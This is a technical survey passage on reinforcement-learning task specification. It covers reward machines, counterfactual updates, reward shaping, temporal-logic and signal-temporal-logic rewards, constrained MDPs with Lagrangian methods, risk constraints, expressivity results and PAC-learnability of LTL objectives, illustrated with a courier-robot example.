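| start | has coffee, 0 | start, 0 | failed, 0 | start, 0 |
| has coffee | has coffee, 0 | done, 1 | failed, 0 | has coffee, 0 |

Suppose the robot steps to the coffee machine, back into the corridor and then into the mail room. The labels are "coffee", none and "mail", so the reward machine moves from "start" to "has coffee", stays there for a step, and then moves to "done". The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the return is 0.81. If the robot visits the mail room first, it gets no reward for that visit and the reward machine stays in "start".

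The formula bans the hazard zone forever, but in this task the ban applies only until the robot reaches the mail room, which ends the episode.

The designer can also change the reward values. A reward of 0.2 for reaching the coffee machine and −1 for entering the hazard zone would distinguish a run that only gets as far as the machine from one that enters the hazard zone, whereas the formula is false of both. The robot can't collect the 0.2 repeatedly, as the boat did with its arrow tile, because no transition leads back to "start". But if the designer put the 0.2 on the transition from "has coffee" to itself under the label "coffee", the robot could earn it repeatedly by staying at the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines do not in general prevent an agent from finding unintended ways to earn reward.

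In the full definition, each machine state gives a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on the environment state and the action. The reward can then include a penalty for using too much force, for example. Any reward that depends only on the current step can therefore be written as a reward machine with one state.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. For example, if there is no maximum number of parcels, it cannot check that a robot has returned exactly as many as it collected. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its name from pushdown automata, which add a stack of unlimited size and can make such comparisons.

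### Reusing one step for every machine state

Ordinary Q-learning works with a reward machine without any changes. The environment and the machine form a product MDP, and the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) for each environment state s, machine state u and action *a*. After a step that leads to s′ and u′ with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′.

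This learner uses the machine only as a memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use it to generate *counterfactual experience*. Suppose the robot has no coffee yet and steps from the corridor into the mail room. Plain Q-learning updates only its estimate for "start", where the step brings no reward. But the table also shows that in "has coffee" the same step would have moved the machine to "done" with a reward of 1, so the learner can update both estimates from one real step. When the robot first finds coffee, it may already have learned the way to the mail room.

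The extra experience is accurate because the robot's movements do not depend on the machine state. Every imagined step follows the environment's real transition probabilities, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning still applies. With a table of estimates, the learner converges to an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state. The 2018 algorithm kept a separate set of estimates for each machine state. This is equivalent when the estimates are in a table, but with neural networks it requires one network per machine state.

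The learner can also use the machine to divide the task into options, which are small policies for parts of the task. It trains one option for each transition between machine states, such as the one from "start" to "has coffee", and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. Each option receives a bonus when it makes its transition, so the learner gets feedback long before the robot completes the whole errand.

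However, an option takes the quickest route to its own goal, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 4 steps from the robot and 12 from the mail room, while another is 6 steps from the robot and 4 from the mail room. The best route uses the second machine and takes 10 steps. The coffee option goes to the nearer machine, so the errand takes 16 steps, and further training will not change that.

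### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who adds rewards for partial progress may change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of extra reward is safe. It uses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and it adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. When we add up these terms over a run, with discounting, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only −Φ(first state) remains, provided that terminal states have potential 0. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount.

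Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, compute the potential automatically from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a tiny environment in which the agent can choose the next label at will, and they work out the best return from each machine state. With γ = 0.9, "has coffee" is worth 1, because the label "mail" earns the reward immediately. "Start" is one step further away and is worth 0.9, and the terminal states are worth 0. The potential is minus these values, which gives the courier the following rewards:

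| Transition | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| stay in "start" | 0 | 0.09 |
| "start" to "has coffee" | 0 | 0 |
| stay in "has coffee" | 0 | 0.1 |
| "has coffee" to "done" | 1 | 2 |
| "start" to "failed" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "has coffee" to "failed" | 0 | 1 |

The successful run above now earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.71. A robot that wanders forever without coffee earns 0.09 per step, or 0.9 in total after discounting. A robot that walks straight into the hazard zone gets 0.9 at once and nothing afterwards. All three returns have risen by 0.9, so their order is the same.

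The immediate reward for entering the hazard zone is still awkward, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it is unavoidable here because the proof requires all terminal states, good and bad, to have the same potential.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested their method on four errands on the office grid, ten crafting tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, and ten tasks in "water world", where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They compared it with plain Q-learning on the product and with two versions of the options method, one of which used the reward machine to discard useless options.

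On the office grid, the new method learned to do all four errands optimally within the 50,000 training steps. The options converged to worse policies, and plain Q-learning did not find an optimal policy in that time. The new method also did best in the crafting world and in water world, where neural networks replaced the tables and the convergence proof no longer applied.

In their longer follow-up article, Toro Icarte and colleagues added Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. One task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, the robot averaged about 9 laps with counterfactual experience and about 6 with options. The robot trained with counterfactual experience had learned to slow down before each turn, whereas the one trained with options ran at full speed to the turning point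 and overshot. The standard algorithm on the product was still no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

The other Half-Cheetah task was designed to favour options. The robot had to run past a series of markers and got its reward only at the last one. A step that earns nothing in the real machine state usually earns nothing in the others either, so counterfactual experience added little. Robots trained with it reached the end in about 120 steps in some runs but were unreliable, while those trained with options got there in under 90.

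The learner needs less experience but more computation, because it makes several updates per step. When one agent learned all ten water-world tasks, training took 3.1 hours with the standard algorithm, 23.4 hours with counterfactual experience and 37.1 hours with options. Reward shaping helped Q-learning and counterfactual experience on the grids, but not in the continuous environments. Camacho and colleagues had also found no benefit from shaping in water world, the only one of their tests that used neural networks.

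All of these tests took place in simulation, with labels that were always correct, and the experimenters wrote the machines themselves.

### What machines can express and formulas cannot

Designers can write formulas when that is easier than building a reward machine by hand. In the method of Camacho and colleagues, the designer lists LTLf formulas and assigns a reward to each. A program then translates each formula into a finite automaton and combines the automata into one reward machine. If the automata have 4, 5 and 6 states, the machine has at most 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 states. In the worst case, the size of an automaton is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, although existing tools often produce much smaller automata.

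The translation gives the reward at every step where the run so far satisfies the formula. So with the courier's formula, the robot would earn 1 at every step after fetching the mail, as long as it avoided the hazard zone. To reward an errand only once, Camacho and colleagues had to add a clause requiring that the robot reach the office only at the last step. A designer could easily forget this clause.

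Every LTLf formula has an equivalent reward machine, but some reward machines have no equivalent formula. For example, a machine with two states can track whether the robot has gone through a door an even or an odd number of times, which no LTLf formula can express. A machine can also give different rewards for different kinds of success. However, an LTLf formula can be much shorter and easier to read than its equivalent machine.

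For infinite runs, the comparison is less one-sided. The relevant class of requirements, called omega-regular, contains every requirement that a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express, including all of LTL. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how a discounted reward machine can go wrong. A robot has to patrol four corner rooms, A, B, C and D, but a dangling electrical wire blocks the corridor from A to B. The robot can take the long way round or try to fix the wire, which has a 1/5 chance of permanently disabling it.

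If the reward machine gives a reward for every completed round, the best policy can be to attempt the repair, for the same reason that the learner preferred policy B to policy A. Suppose the four corridors are equally long. A round takes four corridors once the wire is fixed and six otherwise. In the long run, attempting the repair yields 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 rounds per corridor, and the safe route yields 1/6 ≈ 0.17. The safe route is better under the formula "visit every room infinitely often", and would also be better under the average-reward machines of Le and colleagues.

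A formula cannot express a mild preference. Suppose the robot may collect coffee and mail in either order, but should preferably collect the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. A formula can only require this order or treat both orders as equally good.

Hahn and colleagues combine the two by marking some transitions of a reward machine as accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this, it then maximises the discounted reward. For the patrol, their learner found the safe route after 350,000 episodes, which took less than three minutes of computing.

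This objective may have no best policy, because the agent can earn more by delaying what the formula requires, as in the example of Kazemi and colleagues. If each step of delay earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, delaying for 500 steps earns about 99.3 of a possible 100, and a longer delay always earns slightly more. The same problem could arise in one of the uses that Hahn and colleagues suggest, a boat-racing game in which an agent collects points for hitting targets and never finishes. Adding the requirement "eventually finish" would make the boat finish, but it could still circle for a very long time first.

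To learn such a policy, the agent goes through two phases. In the first, it collects the ordinary reward, and at each step it moves to the second phase with a probability of 1 minus the discount factor. In the second, its only reward is a large bonus for taking accepting transitions, given through the sink scheme described earlier. The bonus must outweigh any gain in ordinary reward, and the size needed again depends on the unknown gap between the best policies and the next best.

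### Inferring a machine that nobody wrote

Researchers can also infer reward machines from data. The most direct way is to record runs with their labels and rewards, then search for a small machine that would have given the same rewards. In another approach, the learner queries a teacher on how to classify particular sequences of labels, proposes a machine, and receives a counterexample if the machine is wrong.

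Inferred reward machines can also help an agent that sees only part of its environment. Suppose the courier robot can see whether the coffee machine is empty only when standing in front of it. In the corridor, the right move depends on what the robot saw earlier. A reward machine with the states "not checked", "empty" and "full" keeps track of this. Inferring such a machine means searching for one that splits the problem into parts in which the current observation is enough to act on.

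Nearly all of these methods need a labelling function, and most assume that it is correct. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the labels and the machine together, without observing any rewards. The method starts from a model of the environment and an expert's behaviour, given as the probability of each action after each history of states. If two histories end in the same environment state but the expert acts differently after them, the machine must be in a different state after each. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint, and a solver searches for labels and transitions that satisfy all the constraints.

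They proved that if the environment has n states and the machine has at most m, histories longer than n × m² add no constraints beyond those from shorter ones. When the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side in the environment, there are at most n × m × m combinations of states, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that leaves both machines in the same final states.

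For a patrol on a 4 × 4 grid with a four-state machine, this bound is 256 steps. In practice, histories of 9 steps were enough to recover the correct machine and labels, but they produced 414 million constraints, occupying about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore had the algorithm choose which histories to test. It started with the 1,152 candidates that fit the histories of up to 6 steps, looked for pairs of histories on which a sample of candidates was split roughly in half, and then checked how the expert behaved after each history.

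This reduced the number of constraints to about 292,000 and the running time from two hours to one. With samples of 200 candidates, the right answer had been identified in 96.6% of trials by the time histories reached 13 steps. With randomly chosen questions, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length.

The method has so far worked only on small grids. It also needs the expert's exact action probabilities, which in practice someone would have to estimate from recorded runs. It returns unnamed groups of squares, so a person still has to recognise which group is the danger zone. It reproduces whatever task the expert was performing, including the expert's mistakes.

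### Real-valued signals and deadlines

The label "hazard" is either true or false, but a robot's sensors measure distances and speeds, and many requirements have deadlines in seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) deals with both. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured values, and its operators carry time intervals. For the courier, we could write

G(distance − 0.5 ≥ 0) and G(coffee implies F[0,60] mail),

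which means that the robot always stays at least half a metre from the hazard and always reaches the mail room within 60 seconds of being at the coffee machine.

STL also assigns each run a *robustness* score, which measures the margin by which the run satisfies the formula. A negative score means the run violates it. For "distance − 0.5 ≥ 0", the score is the distance minus 0.5. "Always" takes the lowest score over its time interval, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. If the robot never comes closer to the hazard than 0.7 metres, the first half of the formula scores 0.2.

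Robustness is hard to use directly as a reward because it depends on the whole run, not only the current step. Giving the learner the full history solves this but makes the input very large. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead translates the formula into an automaton with clocks and turns that into a reward machine. Each visit to the coffee machine starts a new 60-second timer, and several timers can run at once. The reward machine keeps a list of the timers and reassigns a share of the reward to each new one. The robot earns nothing from that share while the timer is running. If it reaches the mail room in time, it earns the share at every later step. Otherwise, it loses the share for good.

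They proved that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a run earns exactly 1 only if it receives the full reward at every step, so the result doesn't cover tasks that take time to complete, where even a perfect policy earns less than 1. And because the reward is split among the timers, a policy that misses one deadline in every run can still earn a fairly high return.

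The experiments used five simulated control tasks, ranging from a cart that balances a pole to a robotic hand. In each, a measured position had to go above 3, then below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required it to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The experiments compared the reward machine with two alternatives, a network that received up to 500 past positions and a recurrent network, which learns its own memory. Without the deadline, policies trained with the reward machine always satisfied the formula, and the alternatives came close in only one of the five environments. With the deadline, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine still gave optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. However, the alternatives used robustness as their reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better memory and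 how much from a better reward.

The list of timers must have a maximum length, which was 50 in these experiments. Once the list is full, the program drops any new timer and its share of the reward, so a formula can create more overlapping deadlines than the machine can track.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) objects that translating whole formulas produces large automata that people find hard to read. It instead uses a small handwritten reward machine, with short STL formulas as the events that trigger its transitions. For example, "the robot has moved less than 10 centimetres in the last 20 seconds" could lead to a terminal state, so that training doesn't waste time on a stuck robot. Such a machine is easy to read, but the designer has to choose the 10 centimetres, the 20 seconds and the reward on every transition.

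## How do constrained Markov decision processes keep safety limits apart from the task?

If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and −1 for entering the hazard zone, a delivery cancels out an entry. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a reward for the task and a separate cost for whatever the designer wants to limit, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many deliveries offset an entry. The best policy has the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit.

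The designer still has to choose the limit, but "at most 0.3 hazard entries per run, on average" has a meaning that people can discuss. The size of a penalty is harder to interpret because, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), it has no straightforward relation to how well the trained policy meets the requirement.

### Definition and exact solution

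The standard treatment is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with a limit d. For a single cost, the problem is to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over the runs of the policy. Discounting makes later harm count for less, as it does with rewards. If runs have a fixed length, the designer can leave the cost undiscounted.

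*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains how to solve a CMDP whose transition probabilities are known. The method describes a policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted share of time the agent spends in state *s* taking action *a*. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in ρ, though not in the policy's action probabilities.

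Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. In symbols, every state s must satisfy

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These equations are linear too, so the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. To turn the solution back into a policy, the designer divides ρ(s, a) by the total share of state s and uses the result as the probability of action *a* there.

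Solving a CMDP never requires memory beyond the current state, because every policy has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. But it may require choosing actions at random.

### A robot that should sometimes take the risk

Suppose the courier robot chooses once between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1 because it crosses the hazard zone. The slow route earns a reward of 4 and has a cost of 0. The limit on expected cost is 0.3.

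If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The best choice within the cost limit is p = 0.3, which earns 5.8. The only deterministic policy within the limit is "always slow", which earns 4.

A company may still prefer a deterministic policy, since it is hard to defend an accident by saying that the robot chose its action at random. Szepesvári raises this accountability problem, but also proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The proof treats the vertices of a graph as states and gives a reward of 1 for leaving one chosen vertex. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound on the return, force it to equal what a policy would earn by coming back to that vertex every N steps, where N is the number of vertices. A deterministic policy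 can meet both only by visiting every vertex once before returning, and finding such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

The best policy in a CMDP can also depend on where runs begin, whereas an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. If half of the courier's runs start in a building with no hazards, the robot can take the fast route with probability 0.6 in the other half, because the harmless runs bring the average back to 0.3.

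### Why a fixed penalty misses the mixture

A learner that lacks the transition probabilities cannot write down the linear program. Most learning methods therefore turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. They work with the Lagrangian,

L = expected return − λ(expected cost − d).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which each step pays r − λc. For the courier, this gives:

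| λ | Fast route, 10 − λ | Slow route | Best choice | Expected cost | Highest L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | always fast | 1 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | any mixture | 0 to 1 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | always slow | 0 | 6.1 |

With a penalty below 6, the learner always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. Above 6, it never takes that route. At exactly 6 the two routes tie, so every mixture of them is equally good and the penalised reward does not favour the right one, p = 0.3.

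Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still play each move a third of the time, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy and beat her.

In practice, a primal-dual algorithm adjusts λ during training. It raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it:

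new λ = λ + η(cost − d), but never below 0.

With a step size η of 0.5, λ rises by 0.35 each time the learner settles on the fast route and falls by 0.15 each time it settles on the slow one. After three rises and seven falls, λ returns to its starting value. Over all of training, the robot has taken the fast route 30% of the time, as it should. But an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either "always fast", with more than three times the permitted cost, or "always slow". Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, reports that methods based on Lagrangians or penalties often oscillate or satisfy their constraints poorly.

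In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give another example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the optimal policy. They add the multiplier λ to the state, have the robot keep updating it after training, and prove that this procedure samples its actions from the optimal policy. With this method, the courier would keep switching between routes as λ moved around 6, taking each in the right proportion.

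### What zero duality gap guarantees

The last column of the table never falls below 5.8, the best reward within the limit. The same kind of bound holds in general, because a policy within the limit has a Lagrangian L at least as large as its return. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes the highest L as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest value and the best return within the limit, and it is zero for the courier.

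Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The theorem also assumes that the agent can choose actions in each state according to any probability distribution.

Their proof depends on mixing policies:

1. Take two different limits and the best policy for each.
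2. Average the occupancy measures of these two policies. Some policy has exactly this averaged measure.
3. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the new policy's return and cost are the averages of the original two.
4. The best return at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best returns. In other words, the best return is a concave function of the limit, and an existing theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

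The courier's best return is concave in the limit d, since it equals 4 + 6d until d reaches 1 and 10 after that. Altman had already shown the basic idea behind this proof in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998), which found that a CMDP's linear program and its dual have the same value under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues allow continuous states and actions.

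The theorem is about values, so the difficulty with the mixture remains. A designer who knows that the right multiplier is 6 and the best value is 5.8 still has to find the policy with p = 0.3.

It also weakens when a neural network, or any other function with finitely many parameters, represents the policy. Suppose the network can imitate any policy with an error of at most ε in each state, measured as the total difference in action probabilities. Paternain and colleagues proved that the dual value then differs from the true optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99, and the constant grows with the size of the multipliers. Their convergence theorem also assumes that, for every λ, the learner gets within a fixed distance of the best penalised policy.

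The dual value may be nearly correct even when the best policy the network can represent earns much less. If the courier's network could represent only "always fast" and "always slow", the dual value would still be 5.8, but the best available policy within the limit would earn 4. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use cannot represent every distribution, because they output only a mean and sometimes a variance. A robot with such a policy can't go left around an obstacle 30% of the time and right 70% of the time without sometimes driving straight at it.

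They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step elsewhere, and it had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved each penalised problem exactly, the gap practically vanished. With only one small policy update per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. They then merged neighbouring squares into blocks, so that the policy had to act the same way throughout each block. The gap grew with block size, and with very large blocks the agent learned no successful policy.

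### What an expected-cost limit permits

Suppose that policy A has a cost of 1 in 30% of its runs, and policy B has a cost of 30 in 1% of its runs. All other runs cost nothing. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.3, so a CMDP with that limit accepts both, even if a cost of 1 is a scratched wall and a cost of 30 is an injured person. Other measures tell them apart:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
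|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of any cost | 30% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 6 |
| Highest possible cost | 1 | 30 |

Statistical guarantees about learning do not ensure that individual runs stay within the limit. For example, a theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries will meet the limit. That probability reflects randomness in the learning process, not the proportion of runs that stay within the limit.

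A probability constraint limits how often the total cost exceeds some level, and the choice of level matters. Requiring "any cost at all in at most 5% of runs" allows B but not A, while requiring "a cost above 5 in at most 0.5% of runs" allows A but not B. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that a designer can write such a constraint as an ordinary CMDP by charging a cost of 1 for each run that goes over the level. But if only 1% of runs go over, the learner gets almost no information from the other 99%.

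Many researchers therefore limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. If the worst 5% of runs have an average cost of at most 2, at most 5% of runs can have a cost above 2. But estimates of this average are also unstable when they depend on a tiny fraction of the runs.

Tangri and Calliess use the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost over all runs instead. Cantelli's inequality states that the probability of a cost of at least ℓ, for any ℓ above the mean, is no more than

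σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

The inequality is conservative. Policy A's cost never exceeds 1, but with a mean of 0.3 and variance of 0.21, the inequality only guarantees that the cost reaches 2 in at most 6.8% of runs. Policy A would therefore fail a 5% limit even though its cost never reaches 2. The algorithm extends Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits how far each update can break a constraint. In all three test environments, the extended algorithm was the only method that reliably kept to the probability limit during training.

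Another approach is to choose the cost so that a limit on its expected value also limits the probability of any unsafe step. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the undiscounted version amounts to requiring that the expected number of unsafe steps be at most δ. The probability of any unsafe step can't exceed this expected number, so it is also at most δ. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the limit on the expected number. If a robot spends ten steps in the hazard zone in 0.5% of its runs and none in the rest, it meets a probability limit of 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the permitted 0.01.

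Averaging safety over time gives a much weaker guarantee than requiring whole runs to be safe. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the whole-run requirement with a minimum average probability of being safe at each step, and acknowledges that meeting this minimum is necessary but not sufficient for whole runs to be safe. A robot that enters the hazard zone for one step in every 200-step run is safe 99.5% of the time, even though every run is unsafe.

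### Limits for every run

The almost-sure constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. With a limit of 0.3 on a single trip, the courier could never take the fast route and would earn 4.

Over many trips, an almost-sure limit need not reduce the reward so much. Suppose the robot makes ten trips with a total cost limit of 3. If it takes the fast route with probability 0.3 each time, it earns a reward of 58 on average but exceeds the limit in about 35% of runs. If it instead counts its fast trips and stops taking the fast route after three, it still earns 58 and never exceeds the limit.

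This requires memory, as the courier's temporal-logic formula did. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sootla and co-authors provided it in 2022 by adding the remaining budget to the state and setting the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeded the budget. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an infinite penalty rules out every run that goes over budget, while a finite penalty above a certain size guarantees only that the best policy meets the expected-cost limit.

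A worst-case constraint, read strictly, covers every possible run, while an almost-sure constraint ignores runs with probability zero, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. In a finite environment with a fixed number of steps, the two are the same. Some applications, such as planetary exploration and healthcare, need a limit on the cost of each step. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent must also satisfy such limits during training.

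Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, still constrain expected cost, but they do so throughout the run. After every sequence of events that can occur, the expected cost from then on must stay within a limit for the current state. For example, a robot's risk of collision should be low not only when it sets out but also from the moment it reaches a narrow passage full of people.

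This small change makes memory necessary again. In Gan and Mandal's example, a run begins in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state, where the agent can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the other two states. A memoryless policy must always refuse the reward, since the agent may have come from the first state. A policy with memory can take the reward when the run began in the second state, which happens half of the time. Gan and Mandal also proved that finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but that an efficient algorithm can compute the actions of a nearly optimal policy with memory.

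### What rewards, limits and formulas can each express

A CMDP can include some temporal-logic requirements as cost constraints. In the courier example, entering the automaton's "failed" memory state incurs a cost of 1. This can happen only once per run, so the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of violating G not hazard. Limiting that cost to 0.3 therefore requires the courier to satisfy the formula with probability at least 0.7.

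In general, no single Markov reward can replace a CMDP. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider how a task ranks all policies, because training rarely finds the best one and the others must therefore be ranked correctly too. They proved that one reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of their returns. Maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold does not produce such a ranking, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

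The courier example shows why, because under the constraint a higher p is better up to 0.3, and any p above 0.3 is worse than any p below it. Under any single reward, the expected return is linear in p, so it can't rise and then fall. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs, as long as the reward does not change over time.

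Abel and colleagues describe another task that no Markov reward can express, in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. As in their two-state example, a reward that makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal also makes it optimal to switch between them. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward exists for a given task and environment, and constructs one if it does.

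Limits can express some tasks that no single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the agent must use each action in exactly one state. No single reward expresses this task, but with a discount factor of 0.9, limits can express it by requiring the discounted number of times the agent takes the second action to be between 2 and 8. This number is about 4.7 and 5.3 for the two acceptable policies, and 0 and 10 for the unacceptable ones.

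Miura proved that limits can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. But this may take as many limits as there are unacceptable policies, and a 4 × 4 grid with four actions has more than four billion policies. No set of limits can allow two policies and rule out a mixture of them. For example, limits cannot require a robot to either always take the fast route or always take the slow one. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected cost between those of the two acceptable policies, so it meets every limit that they both meet.

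A different weakness of LTL is that a formula cannot express a mild preference, as the hot-coffee example showed. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of memoryless policies that each can produce. In an environment without randomness, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Rewards can therefore rank three such policies as good, better and best, but a formula cannot.

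LTL can rank policies in ways that discounted rewards and discounted reward machines cannot. If a robot enters the hazard zone with probability 0.001 at every step, it will eventually enter with probability 1 and violate "G not hazard", so its satisfaction probability is 0. If it never enters, its satisfaction probability is 1. A tiny change in the policy changes a discounted return only slightly, so the return can't reproduce this jump.

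Limits can also express the goal of succeeding in at least half of all runs, with no extra value placed on further successes. Subramani and colleagues show that no objective that scores each run and averages the scores can express this goal, which rules out LTL and reward machines. They found no formalism that was both easy to optimise and able to express nearly everything.

Some instructions don't fit any of the three approaches unless the designer already understands the environment. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start". A robot can obey this without ever going back, because the instruction requires that returning stay possible. LTL formulas describe only what actually happens. A designer could add a label or a cost for states with no way back, but would first have to work out which states those are.

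## Can an agent learn to satisfy a formula from finite experience?

Most reward schemes for LTL come with a proof that the agent learns the right policy if training never ends, or if some parameter is close enough to its limit. In practice, an engineer has to stop training at some point and needs to know how good the policy will be by then. The engineer can calculate in advance how much experience is enough for discounted rewards, but nobody can do this for most LTL formulas without some knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities.

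### What the learner has to promise

The usual standard is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, for example 0.1 and 0.05. The learner must then return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples (single steps in the environment) may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, because nothing else is known beforehand.

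Discounted returns meet this standard because small errors in the model of the environment cause only small errors in the returns. LTL lacks this property, since even a tiny chance per step of entering the hazard zone lowers the satisfaction probability of G not hazard from 1 to 0. Littman and colleagues point out that no finite number of trials can reliably distinguish a probability of 1 from a slightly lower probability.

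Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true.

### Two buildings that look the same

The proof is easiest to follow for the formula F h, "eventually reach h". Suppose the courier robot stands in a lobby, g, between two doors. One leads to the mail room, h, and the other to a cellar, q, which has no way out. Each push opens the chosen door with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in the lobby. In building 1 the left door leads to the mail room, and in building 2 the right door does. The robot can restart in the lobby any number of times during training, but it isn't told which building it is in.

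1. In either building, the best policy keeps pushing the mail-room door and succeeds with probability 1.
2. Take any policy and add up its success probabilities in the two buildings. The sum is exactly 1, because the door that finally opens leads to the mail room in one building and to the cellar in the other. If ε is below 1/2, no policy can therefore be nearly optimal in both.
3. Until a door opens, the robot's experience is the same in both buildings. Whatever policy the learner returns at that point, in at least one building its chance of being nearly optimal is no better than 1/2.
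4. After N pushes, no door has opened with probability (1 − p)^N. In that building, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.

For the failure probability to be at most δ, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

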